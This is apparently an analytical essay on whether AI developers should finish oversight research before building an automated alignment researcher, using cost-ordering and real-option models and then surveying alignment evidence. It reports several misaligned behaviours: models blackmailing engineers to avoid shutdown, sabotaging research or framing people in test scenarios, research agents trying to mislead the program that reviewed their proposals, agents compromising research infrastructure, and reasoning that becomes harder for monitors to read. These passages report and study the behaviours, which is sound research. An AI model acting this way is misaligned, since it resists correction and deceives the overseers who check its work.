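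Imagine a developer that wants to build an automated researcher and needs a method of overseeing it. The developer is willing to pay for four doublings of oversight research like those described earlier, which cost 10 units of money in total and have a 40% chance of success. Building the researcher costs 100 units and has a 90% chance of success.

The ratio of cost to chance of failure is 10 ÷ 0.6, or about 17, for oversight and 100 ÷ 0.1, or 1,000, for the capability. Oversight has the lower ratio, so it should come first. The expected cost is then 10 + 0.4 × 100 = 50, compared with 100 + 0.9 × 10 = 109 if the capability comes first. The project has a 36% chance of success in either order.

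| | Oversight first | Capability first | Both at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | 50 | 109 | 110 |
| Expected gain if the prize is 200 | 22 | −37 | −38 |
| Smallest prize that justifies starting | 139 | 303 | 306 |
| Chance of having the capability without the oversight | 0% | 54% | 54% |

At a prize of 200, the project is worth starting only if oversight comes first. A developer that considered only the other order would reject a project with a positive expected value. The bottom row matters even more if the developer might use the capability anyway, because the table includes wasted money but not the damage an unsafe system could cause.

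These figures are invented, but the order does not depend much on them. Oversight research would still come first unless it cost more than 600, six times as much as the capability. If its cost stayed at 10, it would come first unless its chance of failure was below 1%. People who disagree widely about how hard alignment is could therefore agree on the order, though they might still disagree about whether to begin. With a prize of 200, the project is worth starting only if the oversight research has more than a 12.5% chance of success.

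### When is parallel development better?

Front-loading costs 50 on average and parallel development costs 110, so front-loading saves 60. But the capability arrives later. A rival may launch first, or people may simply wait longer for the benefits. If the delay destroys a share d of the prize, front-loading is better as long as

0.36 × prize × d < 60

At a prize of 2,000, parallel development is better once the delay destroys more than about 8% of the prize, and at 10,000 that threshold falls to 1.7%. Going in order saves a fixed amount of money, but the loss from delay grows with the prize, so a developer that expects enormous gains from AI will find it hard to justify waiting just to save money.

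If a rival launches a similar product first, a company could lose most of its reward while the public loses little. The company might therefore do best to work on the tasks in parallel, even though the public would gain from first trying the task that may be impossible.

Front-loading the oversight research also has less of an advantage if the developer can stop the capability work halfway. Suppose the research takes half as long as the capability work. A developer doing both in parallel can then stop if the research fails, after spending 50 on the capability instead of 100. This lowers the expected cost of parallel development from 110 to 80. With a prize of 2,000, parallel development is then the better choice if the delay from front-loading would destroy more than about 4% of the prize's value.

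A developer can also start only some of the capability work early, ideally the tasks that are slow and cheap. Suppose the prize is 2,000 and the full delay would destroy 5% of it, an expected loss of 36. Running everything in parallel would avoid that loss but add an expected cost of 60, so it is not worthwhile. But if half of the delay came from one item costing 10, such as getting permission for a data centre, starting that item early would avoid an expected loss of 18. The expected cost would be 6, because the oversight research fails 60% of the time.

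In the model of Agnetis and colleagues, the only reason to run tests at the same time is to meet a deadline. Moving a test out of a simultaneous batch and running it afterwards can only save money, since an earlier failure might make it unnecessary. With a deadline, however, the simple ratio rule can go badly wrong. They describe three tests that a team must finish in two rounds, with at most two tests per round. With one choice of numbers, the tests are

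- a test that costs 1 and has a 99% chance of failure
- a free test with a 1% chance of failure
- a test that costs 100 and has a 1% chance of failure.

The free test has the lowest ratio, but if the team runs it alone in the first round, it must run the other two together, and the expected cost is about 100. If the team starts with the test that will probably fail, the expected cost is 2. When time is short, a developer should start with the work most likely to end the project.

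Crama, De Reyck and colleagues (2007) showed in *Managing Technology Risk in R&D Project Planning* that scheduling activities for the greatest net present value is NP-hard when any failure ends the project, so no known method solves every large case quickly. Simulation gives a rougher idea of the tradeoffs. In *A Hybrid Agent-Based and System Dynamics Framework for Modelling Project Execution* (2025), simulated research teams that had to follow a strict order worked more slowly but more predictably than teams that could work in parallel. They completed about 0.1 tasks a week rather than 0.2, and at most two tasks piled up waiting rather than ten.

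The choice becomes more complicated when different organisations do the tasks. Biagi and Denicolo' (2014), in *Timing of Discovery and the Division of Profit With Complementary Innovations*, find that researchers should sometimes pursue complementary innovations one at a time in a set order, even though each is achievable without the others. But when specialised firms do the work, each has an incentive to wait for the others to finish first. An AI company that relied on outside groups for oversight research could face the same problem, with each side waiting to see whether the other's work succeeds.

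### What does the rule assume?

The rule assumes that the tasks are independent, so the result of one does not change another's chance of success or cost. Ünlüyurt (2025), in *Sequential testing problem*, reviews research on such problems and reports that finding the best order becomes NP-complete when the results can depend on each other. Alignment research could break this assumption. If researchers need a capable model to study oversight, the project's chance of success depends on the order of the tasks, and comparing costs is not enough to choose one.

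Another assumption is that the developer knows the average cost of attempting each task. The exact costs can be uncertain, but D could lie anywhere across several orders of magnitude, which makes even the average a guess. A fixed budget helps, because a developer that will fund at most four doublings knows the most it can lose and can estimate the chance of success within that budget.

If the budget is fixed, however, a developer whose research fails learns only that it did not succeed within that budget, not that it never will. After four failed doublings in the earlier example, there is a 50% chance that the problem is impossible and a one in six chance that the next doubling would solve it.

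Finally, the rule assumes that the developer can tell whether the research has succeeded. Agnetis and colleagues specify that a test never passes a faulty part or rejects a good one. Suppose instead that the developer mistakes failed oversight research for a success one time in five. The developer then builds the capability 52% of the time, and in nearly a quarter of those cases its oversight method does not work. Starting with oversight still takes far less, at 62 units against 109, but it no longer guarantees that the developer builds only what it can use safely. Bowkis and colleagues' concern about undetected errors therefore applies to front-loading as well as to handing the research to AI.

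The savings also depend on the developer being willing to stop. If it would build the capability whatever the oversight research found, it would spend 110 whenever it finished both tasks, and doing the research first would save nothing.

### Should the hardest part always come first?

*Focus on the Hardest Part First*, a post written for alignment researchers, gives advice close to the rule. If a research plan needs solutions to problems A, B and C, and C might be unsolvable, researchers should not avoid C by working on A, because that work would be wasted if C turned out to be impossible. According to the post, the temptation to work on A is especially strong when A gives quick feedback, because researchers constantly feel they are making progress. The measurable faults that AI agents have learned to reduce in models are problems that give quick feedback.

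"Hard" can mean likely to fail, which is a reason to try a task earlier, or expensive, which is a reason to try it later. Suppose the example also includes a check on whether the planned site can get enough electricity, which costs 1 and has a 10% chance of ending the project. Its ratio of cost to chance of failure is 10, so it should come before the oversight research, even though it is far more likely to succeed. Doing the check first lowers the expected cost of the whole project only slightly, from 46.4 to 46.

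A high cost can also put a very uncertain task last. If the missing oversight method needed a new theory costing 700, with the same 60% chance of failure, its ratio of cost to chance of failure would be about 1,170. The rule would then put the capability first, at an expected cost of 730 instead of 740. A developer worried about having a dangerous capability with no way to oversee it could reasonably ignore a difference that small. Steinhardt (2018), in *Research as a stochastic decision process*, recommends that researchers rank tasks by how informative they are per unit of time, and argues that ranking them by difficulty or by how quickly they can be finished is often counterproductive.

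The post makes an exception when solving A would help with C or show whether C is tractable. A reader added that easier versions of a problem can provide the tools and intuition needed for the hard one. This is a fair point about research, and it challenges the rule's assumption that the tasks are independent, which leaves out the value of work on A that improves the chances of C.

Another reader asked whether people could get most of the benefit without solving the hardest part. The post's author replied that partly solving alignment doesn't help, because a 90% aligned system would still kill people. If that is true, the rule applies in full. But if imperfect oversight reduces the danger somewhat, work on the easier parts keeps some value even when the hardest part fails, so there is less reason to leave them until last. Nobody has settled which is right, and the answer may differ between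 an automated researcher and a superintelligence.

A cheap test of the hard part can be better than either front-loading or parallel development. Suppose a pilot study costs 2, takes a fifth as long as the full oversight research, and exposes half of the cases in which that research would fail. If the pilot finds no problem, the developer starts the full research and the capability together. The expected cost is 2 + 0.7 × 110 = 79. If the prize is 2,000 and the full delay would destroy 8.3% of it, front-loading and parallel development are each worth 610. Running the pilot first is worth about 629, because it avoids much of the waste and most of the delay. This calculation depends on finding a pilot that exposes half the failures, which is hard to confirm without an answer key.

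## How much is it worth to keep the choice open until the research reports?

A developer that finishes its oversight research before building the automated researcher can still decide not to build it. Economists call this a *real option*, meaning the right, but not the obligation, to make, delay or abandon an investment after learning more. The term comes from finance, where an option lets its holder buy or sell a share at a fixed price.

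In *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994), the economists Dixit and Pindyck applied the idea to factories, equipment and new products. A firm usually cannot recover the money it invests in these and does not know what they will earn. If it can also wait for better information, waiting has a value that a simple comparison of expected costs and returns leaves out.

One of their examples, retold on the discussion site EA Forum, is a factory that costs $1,600 and makes one item a year, which sells for $200 today. Next year the price will move to $300 or $100, with equal chances, and stay there. At 10% interest, building now has an expected gain of $600. If the firm waits a year and builds only if the price rises, the expected gain is $773 in today's money. Waiting loses a year's sales but raises the expected gain by $173, because the firm doesn't build if the price falls.

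### Decisions that cannot be undone

Environmental economists had developed a similar idea twenty years earlier. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, examined whether to build a ring road around Paris through public forests. Henry showed that planners who replace every uncertain quantity with its average make irreversible decisions too often, even if they don't mind risk. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, introduced what economists now call *quasi-option value*. The OECD defines it as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment.

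Suppose that clearing a forest would earn 10 this decade. After that, the cleared land will be worth either 100 more than the forest or 60 less, with equal chances, and planners will know which by the end of the decade. Clearing now is worth 10 + 20 = 30 on average. Waiting a decade and clearing only if the news is good is worth 50 on average, so the planners should wait. Waiting and then clearing regardless of the news would be worth only 20. The quasi-option value is the difference between 50 and 20, which is 30.

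If clearing the forest earned 40 this decade instead of 10, clearing now would be worth 60 and the planners should go ahead, although the quasi-option value would still be 30. Arrow and Fisher accepted this. *Quasi-Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1985) explains that the possibility of learning strengthens the case for waiting but does not always make waiting the better choice. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) argues that quasi-option value and Dixit and Pindyck's option value are formally equivalent. Both measure the gain from choosing after the news arrives instead of before.

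AI developers can partly reverse some of their commitments. For example, they can move computing power from an abandoned model to another, as OpenAI's researchers seem to have done in August. But they cannot undo a catastrophe caused by a model they have released, so the argument for delaying a model's release is stronger than the argument for delaying spending on it.

### When does waiting teach anything?

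In the factory and forest examples, the news arrives whatever people do, which is rarely true of research. In *Investments of Uncertain Cost*, Pindyck (1992) separates two kinds of uncertainty about a project's cost. *Input cost uncertainty* comes from outside the project, because wages, prices and regulations change whether or not the firm is building. *Technical uncertainty* is about how much time, effort and material the job will take, and the firm resolves it only by doing the work.

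Pindyck gives a small example of each. In the first, a project pays $3.20 and costs $3 today, but next period it will cost $2 or $4 with equal probability. Building now earns $0.20. Waiting and building only if the cost falls earns $0.60 on average, so the firm should wait.

In the second example, the project pays $2.80 and its first phase costs $1. There is an even chance that this phase completes the project and an even chance that the firm will need a second phase costing $4. The average total cost is $3, so a standard calculation would reject the project. But the firm can quit after the first phase if it would need the second, which makes the expected gain

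−1 + 0.5 × 2.80 = $0.40

The firm should therefore start. Waiting would gain it nothing, because only the first phase can show whether the second is necessary.

In Pindyck's full model, the firm invests as long as the expected cost of finishing is below a critical level. The table gives that level for a project that pays 10, when the interest rate is 5% and the firm can spend at most 2 a year.

| | No outside uncertainty | Outside costs vary by 20% a year |
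|---|---|---|
| No technical uncertainty | 8.9 | 4.9 |
| Standard deviation of cost equal to expected cost | 13.8 | 7.6 |

When a project has a lot of technical uncertainty, which only doing the work can resolve, a firm should sometimes start it even if it expects the project to lose money, because it can stop if the work goes badly. Outside uncertainty, which would resolve without the work, has the opposite effect, and a moderate amount is enough to outweigh a great deal of technical uncertainty. The firm therefore has to ask how much of a research project's uncertainty is of each kind.

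Pindyck applied the model to American nuclear power stations at the end of 1982. A kilowatt of capacity was worth about $2,000, and the average plant's expected cost was $1,435. Technical uncertainty alone raised the highest acceptable cost from $1,550 to between $1,609 and $1,881. But regulations were also changing unpredictably, and even a low estimate of that uncertainty reduced the limit to less than $1,300, which made the average plant a bad investment. With a high estimate, it was worth stopping work on plants 40% complete, assuming that work could stop at no cost and resume later.

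Crouzet and Eberly (2026), in *R&D Uncertainty and Cycles*, use Pindyck's model to explain why American firms cut research less than other investment during recessions, when uncertainty tends to rise. A drug company learns nothing about whether a drug works by postponing the trial. In quarterly data since 1950, investment in equipment and buildings had a correlation of 0.73 with swings in private-sector output, compared with 0.45 for research and development. The pattern fits the theory but does not prove that uncertainty is the cause. Other economists have proposed different explanations, such as the cost of adjusting research spending.

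### Delay the capability, start the research

Uncertainty about scalable oversight is mostly technical, meaning that people reduce it only by doing the research. If everyone stopped working on debate for five years, nobody would know any more about whether it works on much stronger models. For the team building the automated researcher, though, the same uncertainty is external. The team can wait to see what the oversight researchers find, but improving capabilities will not supply a missing oversight method.

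The theory therefore supports delaying the capability while starting the alignment research. It doesn't support delaying both, because then nobody does the work that would resolve the uncertainty.

The earlier ordering example, in which front-loading costs 50 on average and succeeds 36% of the time, can show what delaying both would cost. Suppose the prize is 2,000 and front-loading causes a delay that destroys 20% of it. Front-loading is then worth

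0.36 × 1,600 − 50 = 526

If the developer first does nothing for the same length of time and loses another 20% of the remaining prize, the project is worth only 411. The idle period would be worthwhile only if something elsewhere raised the oversight research's chance of success from 40% to about 51%. Better AI tools from other companies might do that, but nobody would build those tools if every developer delayed both kinds of work.

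This argument assumes that people can study oversight without building the full capability. Fisher and Hanemann call this *independent learning*, as opposed to *dependent learning*, in which only development produces the information. Biologists can study the medicinal value of a forest's plants without clearing the forest, but an oil company may have to drill to find out whether an offshore site has enough oil.

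Fisher and Hanemann agree that the case for some development is stronger when learning depends on it. How much development is justified depends on how soon the information appears. An exploratory well, for example, is a far smaller project than a whole oil field. If researchers can study oversight only on capable models, a developer has a reason to build a model for that research, but not necessarily to build the whole automated researcher and put it to work.

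### Adding the harm from an unsafe release

In the ordering example, front-loading the oversight research saves 60, which is the value of the option to abandon the capability if the research fails. The option is worth that much only to a developer that would otherwise have developed both in parallel. With a prize of 200, parallel development would lose money, so the developer wouldn't start the project without the option, and the option is worth the project's whole value of 22.

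With a prize of 2,000 and a 20% loss from delay, the expected loss from delay is 0.36 × 400 = 144. Waiting saves only 60, so parallel development comes out ahead by 84. This calculation still leaves out the harm from an unsafe system, and parallel development has a 54% chance of producing a working capability with no oversight method.

Let q be the chance that the developer deploys the capability anyway, and let H be the resulting loss, after subtracting anything the system earns. Front-loading is better when

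0.54 × q × H > 84

which means that q × H must be more than about 156.

| Chance of deploying anyway (q) | Loss above which front-loading is better (H) |
|---|---|
| 100% | 156 |
| 50% | 311 |
| 10% | 1,556 |
| 1% | 15,556 |

If there is a 10% chance that the developer would deploy the system without oversight, a loss smaller than the prize is enough to justify front-loading. At 1%, the loss must exceed about eight times the prize. People who fear the loss of human control over AI have far larger losses in mind, so for them parallel development is defensible only if the developer is almost certain to hold back or if waiting would forfeit much of the prize. Losing half the prize to delay would raise the threshold for q × H to 556.

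The threshold also depends on how much of the damage the decision-maker expects to bear. A company that expected to bear a tenth of it would not switch to front-loading until q × H reached about 1,556. If q × H were between 156 and 1,556, the company would choose parallel development even though front-loading would be better once all the damage was counted.

Front-loading helps less if the developer may misjudge the research. Suppose, as before, that it mistakes one failure in five for a success. After such a mistake, it releases an unsafe system under either plan, so front-loading prevents only the releases that the developer would have known were unsafe. Front-loading also saves less money, so the threshold rises from 156 to about 222.

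### Does faster progress favour committing sooner?

Rapid progress in AI can be a reason to experiment early but commit late. In *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, Tewari (2026) models a firm that can install an AI system now, run a pilot, or wait for next year's models. If the firm installs the system, it earns money at once but gets only part of any later improvement. A pilot earns no money, but the firm learns skills it can use later and can drop the pilot at little cost.

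In one set of illustrative figures, today's best AI has a value of 1 and an installed system captures 20% of later improvement. If the firm expects next year's AI to reach 1.8, the pilot is worth 0.117, waiting 0.014 and installing now −0.098. If it expects 2.4, the pilot is worth 0.726, waiting 0.160 and installing now 0.016. Faster expected progress makes every choice more valuable, but it raises the pilot's value most. The ranking changes if the installed system captures most of the later improvement. If it captures 90% and the firm expects 2.4, installing now is worth 0.947 and beats the pilot.

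Tewari's result depends on whether the pilot's lessons still apply to a different model. A pilot study of oversight likewise has little lasting value if it only reveals the quirks of one model. Tewari also assumes that the firm can't affect the pace of progress. This is realistic for a company that buys AI, but a leading developer causes some of the progress and can slow it by delaying its own work. Tewari's figures are not estimates from real projects. Tewari works for a firm that invests in AI companies.

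### Where the comparison with finance breaks down

Traders can price many financial options by finding a combination of other assets with the same payoff. Pindyck uses this method for outside cost risks, assuming that some traded portfolio moves with them. Pindyck notes that without such a portfolio, theory offers no way to choose the discount rate except by making assumptions about people's attitudes to risk. No traded asset tracks whether scalable oversight will work.

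Pindyck also assumes that investors can spread technical risk across many unrelated projects, so that the failures average out. That assumption is reasonable for a drug or a power station. But if alignment turned out to be impossible, every company that depended on it would be affected at once, and nobody could protect themselves from a global catastrophe by spreading their investments.

The probabilities are also hard to estimate. A trader can use a share's price history to estimate how much the price moves, but there is no comparable record behind the 40% chance of success in the example. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that a developer in this position cannot safely discount the worst outcomes. Tan cites earlier work in economics that favours strong precaution when the chances of catastrophe are deeply uncertain.

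A developer can still work out which probabilities would change its decision. In the example, if q × H were 500, front-loading would be better whenever the oversight research had less than about a 60% chance of success.

A developer can also lose much of the value of waiting when a rival launches first, whereas an option on a share lasts until its expiry date whatever other investors do. In Tan's model of a race, the winner takes nearly the whole prize, and a catastrophe hurts both developers equally, whoever causes it. The expected harm from a catastrophe is therefore the same whether a developer launches or lets its rival launch, so a worse catastrophe does not make either developer more willing to wait.

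A rival weakens the case for front-loading in the ordering example too. If there is a 50% chance that a rival would cause the same loss anyway, waiting prevents only half the expected harm, and the threshold for q × H doubles to 311. If the rival were certain to cause it, no loss would be large enough to justify waiting. This matters less for a developer with a long lead, which can finish the oversight research before any rival is ready to launch.

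## Can alignment research be done before the capable systems exist?

The case for delaying a capability while starting the alignment research assumes that people can do the research without the capability. Many researchers doubt this. If they are right, people who start early could spend years on the wrong problems.

David Collingridge described a general version of this difficulty in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). A new technology is easy to change, but nobody knows yet what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, people depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive.

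Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) applies similar reasoning to alignment. It argues that safety researchers need to work on the most capable models, known as frontier models. Together with a claim made by developers who want to automate alignment research, the argument has three premises:

1. The most serious failures may appear only in systems near human ability.
2. Researchers must test safety methods on capable models, because some methods do not work on small ones and others may change as models grow.
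3. Capable models can do much of the research, so it will go faster once they exist.

Anthropic says that if future models are very dangerous, only large models are likely to provide convincing evidence of it. Much alignment research also requires a developer's level of access, because it involves retraining a model or studying its internal workings.

### Do the serious failures appear only in capable models?

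In 2025, Anthropic reported that models from several companies, when placed in fictional dilemmas, sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) traces the behaviour of the Claude 4 models mainly to a gap in their safety training, which consisted almost entirely of conversations. This had worked well while people mostly chatted with models, but it did not prepare the models to use tools and act on their own.

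The episode supports the first premise only in part. Researchers could not have observed the problem in a model that only chatted. But a new way of using models exposed it, well before the models were capable enough for the failure to be catastrophic.

Some safety methods also become less reliable as models improve. Developers often look for bad intentions in the reasoning a model writes before it acts. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. A team that tested this kind of monitoring only on the older models would overestimate how well it works on the newer ones.

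Many other failures appear in small models, including deception, flattery and reward hacking. Researchers can also create a failure on purpose. In 2023, Anthropic planned to train harmful tendencies, such as deception, into models too weak to be dangerous and measure how they change with model size. It did not plan to do this with models capable of serious harm, so even a company at the frontier expected to study some of the worst failures in weaker systems.

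The remaining disagreement is about failures that nobody has seen yet. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic (evhub, 2025) considers most current models fairly well aligned but is still very worried about future ones.

### How well do safety methods transfer?

*Transfer* is how far safety knowledge gained on one model holds for a stronger one. There is better evidence on the related question of whether training a model to behave well in some situations improves its behaviour in very different ones.

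Kutasov and colleagues tested this on Claude Sonnet 4 with scenarios that tempted it to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. The model misbehaved 22% of the time. They trained it on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting very similar temptations, which lowered the rate only to 15%. When the examples also showed the AI reasoning about its values, the rate fell to about 3%. Nearly tripling the data lowered it to about 1%.

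They then tried training data that looked much less like the test. In these conversations, a person faces an ethical dilemma and the AI gives careful advice. Training on 3 million tokens of these conversations (a token is a word or part of a word) worked as well as training on 85 million tokens of the test-like examples. The resulting model also scored best overall on a broader audit of misbehaviour.

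The quality of the answers mattered a great deal. The researchers had Claude rewrite each one to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. Without that step, the model misbehaved 19% of the time. In separate experiments, training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The benefits of the constitution training also lasted through later reinforcement learning.

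Training directly on the test was riskier. Anthropic did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which then almost never blackmailed anyone but misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations. Such training can remove a warning sign while leaving much of the underlying problem, which is a serious drawback for a developer using the test to decide whether to proceed.

Anthropic has used the improved methods on every production model since Opus 4.5 and has seen better behaviour. Kutasov and colleagues still have no systematic evidence about how the methods scale, and they accept that stronger models may need different ones. Seven months later, Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible if good generalisation is possible but hard.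 A developer relying on early research would need to predict which methods will generalise, which nobody can yet do reliably.

The agents that learned to reduce measurable faults provide more direct evidence about transfer between models. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had these agents develop methods on open models with 2 to 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). For all ten faults studied, the chosen method still worked on a model 1.8 to 4.7 times the size. Methods developed against a single benchmark did not generalise, so the variety of tests mattered.

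These are small steps compared with past advances. Anthropic attributes most of the improvement from GPT-2 to GPT-3 to about 250 times more computing power. Model size and computing power are different measures, but success at 4.7 times the size is still weak evidence about a jump that large. Chen and colleagues also did not test whether the improvements survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, which frontier models normally go through.

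### How much of the research can AI do?

Wen and colleagues believe that a shortage of human researchers now limits alignment progress, because there are far more promising ideas than people to test them. AI agents could relieve that shortage, and they are improving quickly. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the share of two-to-four-hour research tasks that OpenAI's agents finish without human help doubled between March and October, to 46%. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the share rose from 13% to 35%.

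Success rates varied widely with the type of work, reaching 79% for monitoring training runs. These figures cover OpenAI's research tasks in general, so they do not show how well agents do on alignment research. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that agents' research abilities are also getting harder to measure.

The agents in the study by Chen and colleagues worked in teams of five. Each read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained a model for about 30 minutes and saw its score before trying again. Anthropic reports that, on deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap between the original model and a perfect score, compared with 20% for human researchers. The agents took 6.4 hours on average to beat the best human idea on each of the seven faults for which people proposed one. An agent cost about $4 an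 hour, while the researchers earned $150.

However, the comparison gave the agents an advantage. The 28 human researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while each agent score was the best of roughly 150 attempts. The study is therefore better evidence that agents can cheaply try many methods than that they have better judgement. But starting the agents from a human idea did not improve their results, so they may need less guidance on this kind of task than people expect.

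In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to align an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly stronger model. It tested more than 50 sets of training data over about 60 hours. The best set had only about 2,400 examples and raised the model's score on an automated behaviour audit to 65%, compared with 72% for the released version. Supporters of building the capabilities first hope for something close to this, with one generation of models aligning the next. But the two models had nearly the same score on an index of general ability (156 and 158), and the audit covered ten known faults.

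### Can unverified models solve verification?

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith's target is AI that can safely do alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. Developers who built it could do everything human researchers would have done, but much faster. However, it is hard for them to know they have built it, because a model can pass every available test and still give bad advice on questions no test covers.

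Bowkis and colleagues consider two ways of making agents reliable at the parts of alignment research that people judge badly. One is to train agents on easier tasks and hope that the skill carries over. For example, developers might train an agent to predict the results of existing honesty tests, hoping it could then design a better one. But if the existing tests do not measure honesty well, the agent may learn little about it. To confirm that the agent had learned the right thing, people would have to judge the new test themselves, which is the task they needed help with.

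The other way is to use scalable oversight to improve people's judgement, but scalable oversight is the research the agents are supposed to finish. Researchers also currently have no good way to combine many uncertain results that depend on the same assumptions.

Relying on AI for alignment research is not circular when people can check the work without trusting the AI. If an agent proves a theorem about the rules of debate, a proof-checking program can confirm the proof. People can also inspect code and rerun experiments. An untrusted agent can therefore do a great deal of alignment research, as long as people do not rely on it to judge whether a theorem's assumptions fit real models or whether an experiment measures what it is meant to.

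Agents can also cheat, even when success is measurable. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most cases the agent retrained the same model in the hope of a lucky score, but in eight it tried to mislead the program that reviewed its proposals. None of the study's reported successes came from these attempts. The researchers note that their agents were not trying hard to escape detection, and a more determined one might tamper with the scoring.

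### Research that needs years of thought

Even if AI can do much of the research, some of it may be hard to speed up. In 2022 Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, distinguished research that many people can do in parallel from research in which each insight depends on the last. Hiring more people helps much less with the second kind, and Soares thought alignment needs a good deal of it. If powerful AI arrives sooner, a later burst of effort may therefore not make up for the lost time.

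A simple formula shows what is at stake. Suppose a problem needs s years of thinking that must happen in sequence and w researcher-years of work that n researchers can share. The total time is then

T = s + w ÷ n

If a problem requires 5 years of sequential work (s) and 100 researcher-years of work that can be divided among researchers (w), 20 researchers need 10 years to solve it. A thousand researchers, most of them AI agents, still need 5.1 years. If people completed four years of the sequential work before those agents arrived, only 1.1 years would remain.

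Early work saves less time if AI also speeds up the sequential thinking. If the agents reason ten times faster than people, they need 0.6 years without early work and 0.2 years with it, a difference of less than five months. The value of early theoretical work therefore depends heavily on whether AI can produce a chain of new insights quickly or can only run many projects at once. Some experiments may also be hard to speed up. Chen and colleagues expect that harder failures may appear only when agents work for days, and that researchers will need many such runs to study them.

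Early work can also go in the wrong direction. The philosopher Toby Ord argued in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014) that people working long before a danger arrives see it less clearly, so work on specific solutions is often more useful later. However, he thought early effort was especially valuable for choosing a direction, improving researchers' skills and bringing more people into the field, because all later work benefits from it.

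Theory has misled AI researchers before. For a long time, they widely assumed that neural networks might get stuck on poor solutions during training, but this turned out to matter much less than they feared. They also did not expect that tiny changes to an image could make a network misidentify it. Anthropic cites both examples as reasons to work closely with real systems.

Some leading teams have moved away from long-term theory. According to Lindsey, Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, now focuses more on work that could help safety within about 18 months. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes a similar move at Google DeepMind, away from fully reverse-engineering networks and towards problems where experiments show whether a method works. If Soares is right, these changes leave less effort for the research that most needs an early start.

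### Which research can start now?

The argument for working at the frontier applies to some alignment research much more than to the rest.

| What the research needs | Examples | What it cannot settle |
|---|---|---|
| No frontier model | Proofs about debate, standards for success, ways to combine related evidence | Whether real models fit the assumptions |
| A stand-in for the future system | Non-experts overseeing work that experts can check, small models trained to deceive | Whether the results hold above human ability |
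| The real system | Whether it recognises tests, whether its written reasoning can be trusted, the final safety assessment | How its successors will behave |

Researchers can study a surprisingly large part of scalable oversight using stand-ins for superhuman systems. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using tasks that an expert can judge but a non-expert cannot judge without help. The non-expert evaluates an AI's work using an oversight method, and the expert then checks the verdict. A non-expert facing a capable model is in roughly the position everyone would be in with a superhuman one.

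They also suggest using research projects that ended after a model's training data was collected. The researchers know the outcomes, which are not in the training data, so they can test the model on realistic questions that require judgement. Another proposal is to tell one agent to hide errors in a set of research papers and have a team of people and AI assistants look for them, to learn which kinds of error escape review.

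Experiments on stand-ins for superhuman systems can only cover questions that some person can answer, because an expert has to check the answers. A superhuman system might find arguments that no expert can follow, or make mistakes unlike any that people make. Bowkis and colleagues say that researchers can currently test alignment methods reliably only on models less capable than people.

A need for the real system does not mean that all the research must wait for it. In the earlier ordering example, oversight research costs 10 and has a 40% chance of success, and the capability costs 100. Suppose that 6 of the 10 pays for research that needs no advanced model and has a 60% chance of success. The other 4 pays for final tests that succeed two times in three, and these need a study model that takes up 30 of the capability's cost. If the developer stops after any failure, the expected cost is

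6 + 0.6 × (30 + 4) + 0.4 × 70 = 54.4

This is only slightly more than the expected cost of 50 if the research needed no model, and half the expected cost of 109 of building the capability first. Even if the final tests required the complete capability, doing the other research first would lower the expected cost to about 68. The chance of ending up with a working capability and no oversight method would be 18% instead of 54%.

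Building a model for study carries some risk because a system can do damage before its release, as OpenAI's agents did when they compromised the company's research infrastructure. Having the model also tempts its developer to deploy it. Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and chose to use it for safety research rather than release it. By March 2023 it had begun to deploy Claude, explaining that the gap between Claude and publicly available systems had narrowed.

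### Safety research that also advances capabilities

Some alignment research speeds up the capabilities that depend on it. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, made AI assistants much easier to sell, and researchers have long argued about whether it counted as safety research. Anthropic believes it did, because later methods such as debate training built on it and because more honest models are better research assistants. Anthropic also hopes developers will invest more in safety if safer models are more useful.

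Those benefits have to be weighed against the time lost. Suppose alignment needs 100 more units of progress and the dangerous capability needs 50. If each project adds three units to alignment and two to capabilities, then after 25 projects the capability would be finished and alignment would still be 25 units short. Because twice as much alignment work remains, such projects must advance alignment more than twice as much as capabilities to finish alignment first.

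Nobody can measure these quantities precisely, but the example shows why "mostly safety" may not be good enough when alignment is far behind. It is also a reason to prefer research with little commercial use, such as finding flaws in existing safety methods. Anthropic calls this *alignment science* and separates it from work on new methods for making models helpful and honest. Anthropic also generally does not publish its capabilities research, to avoid speeding up other developers.

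The largest spillover may come from the automated researcher that OpenAI hopes will help with alignment. An agent that can raise a model's honesty score by trying many training methods could probably raise its coding score the same way. Chen and colleagues worry that capabilities would then improve faster than alignment, because feedback on capabilities is easier to get.

Developers who stay close enough to the frontier to do alignment research can also advance capabilities. *The Checklist*, an essay on what success in AI safety would involve, treats keeping up on capabilities as part of the safety plan because safety work depends largely on access to frontier technology. Anthropic acknowledges that this is a difficult trade-off, since safety-minded research could speed up the deployment of dangerous systems. If several developers follow the same reasoning, each has to keep up with the others,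 and all of them have less time for research that doesn't need a frontier model.

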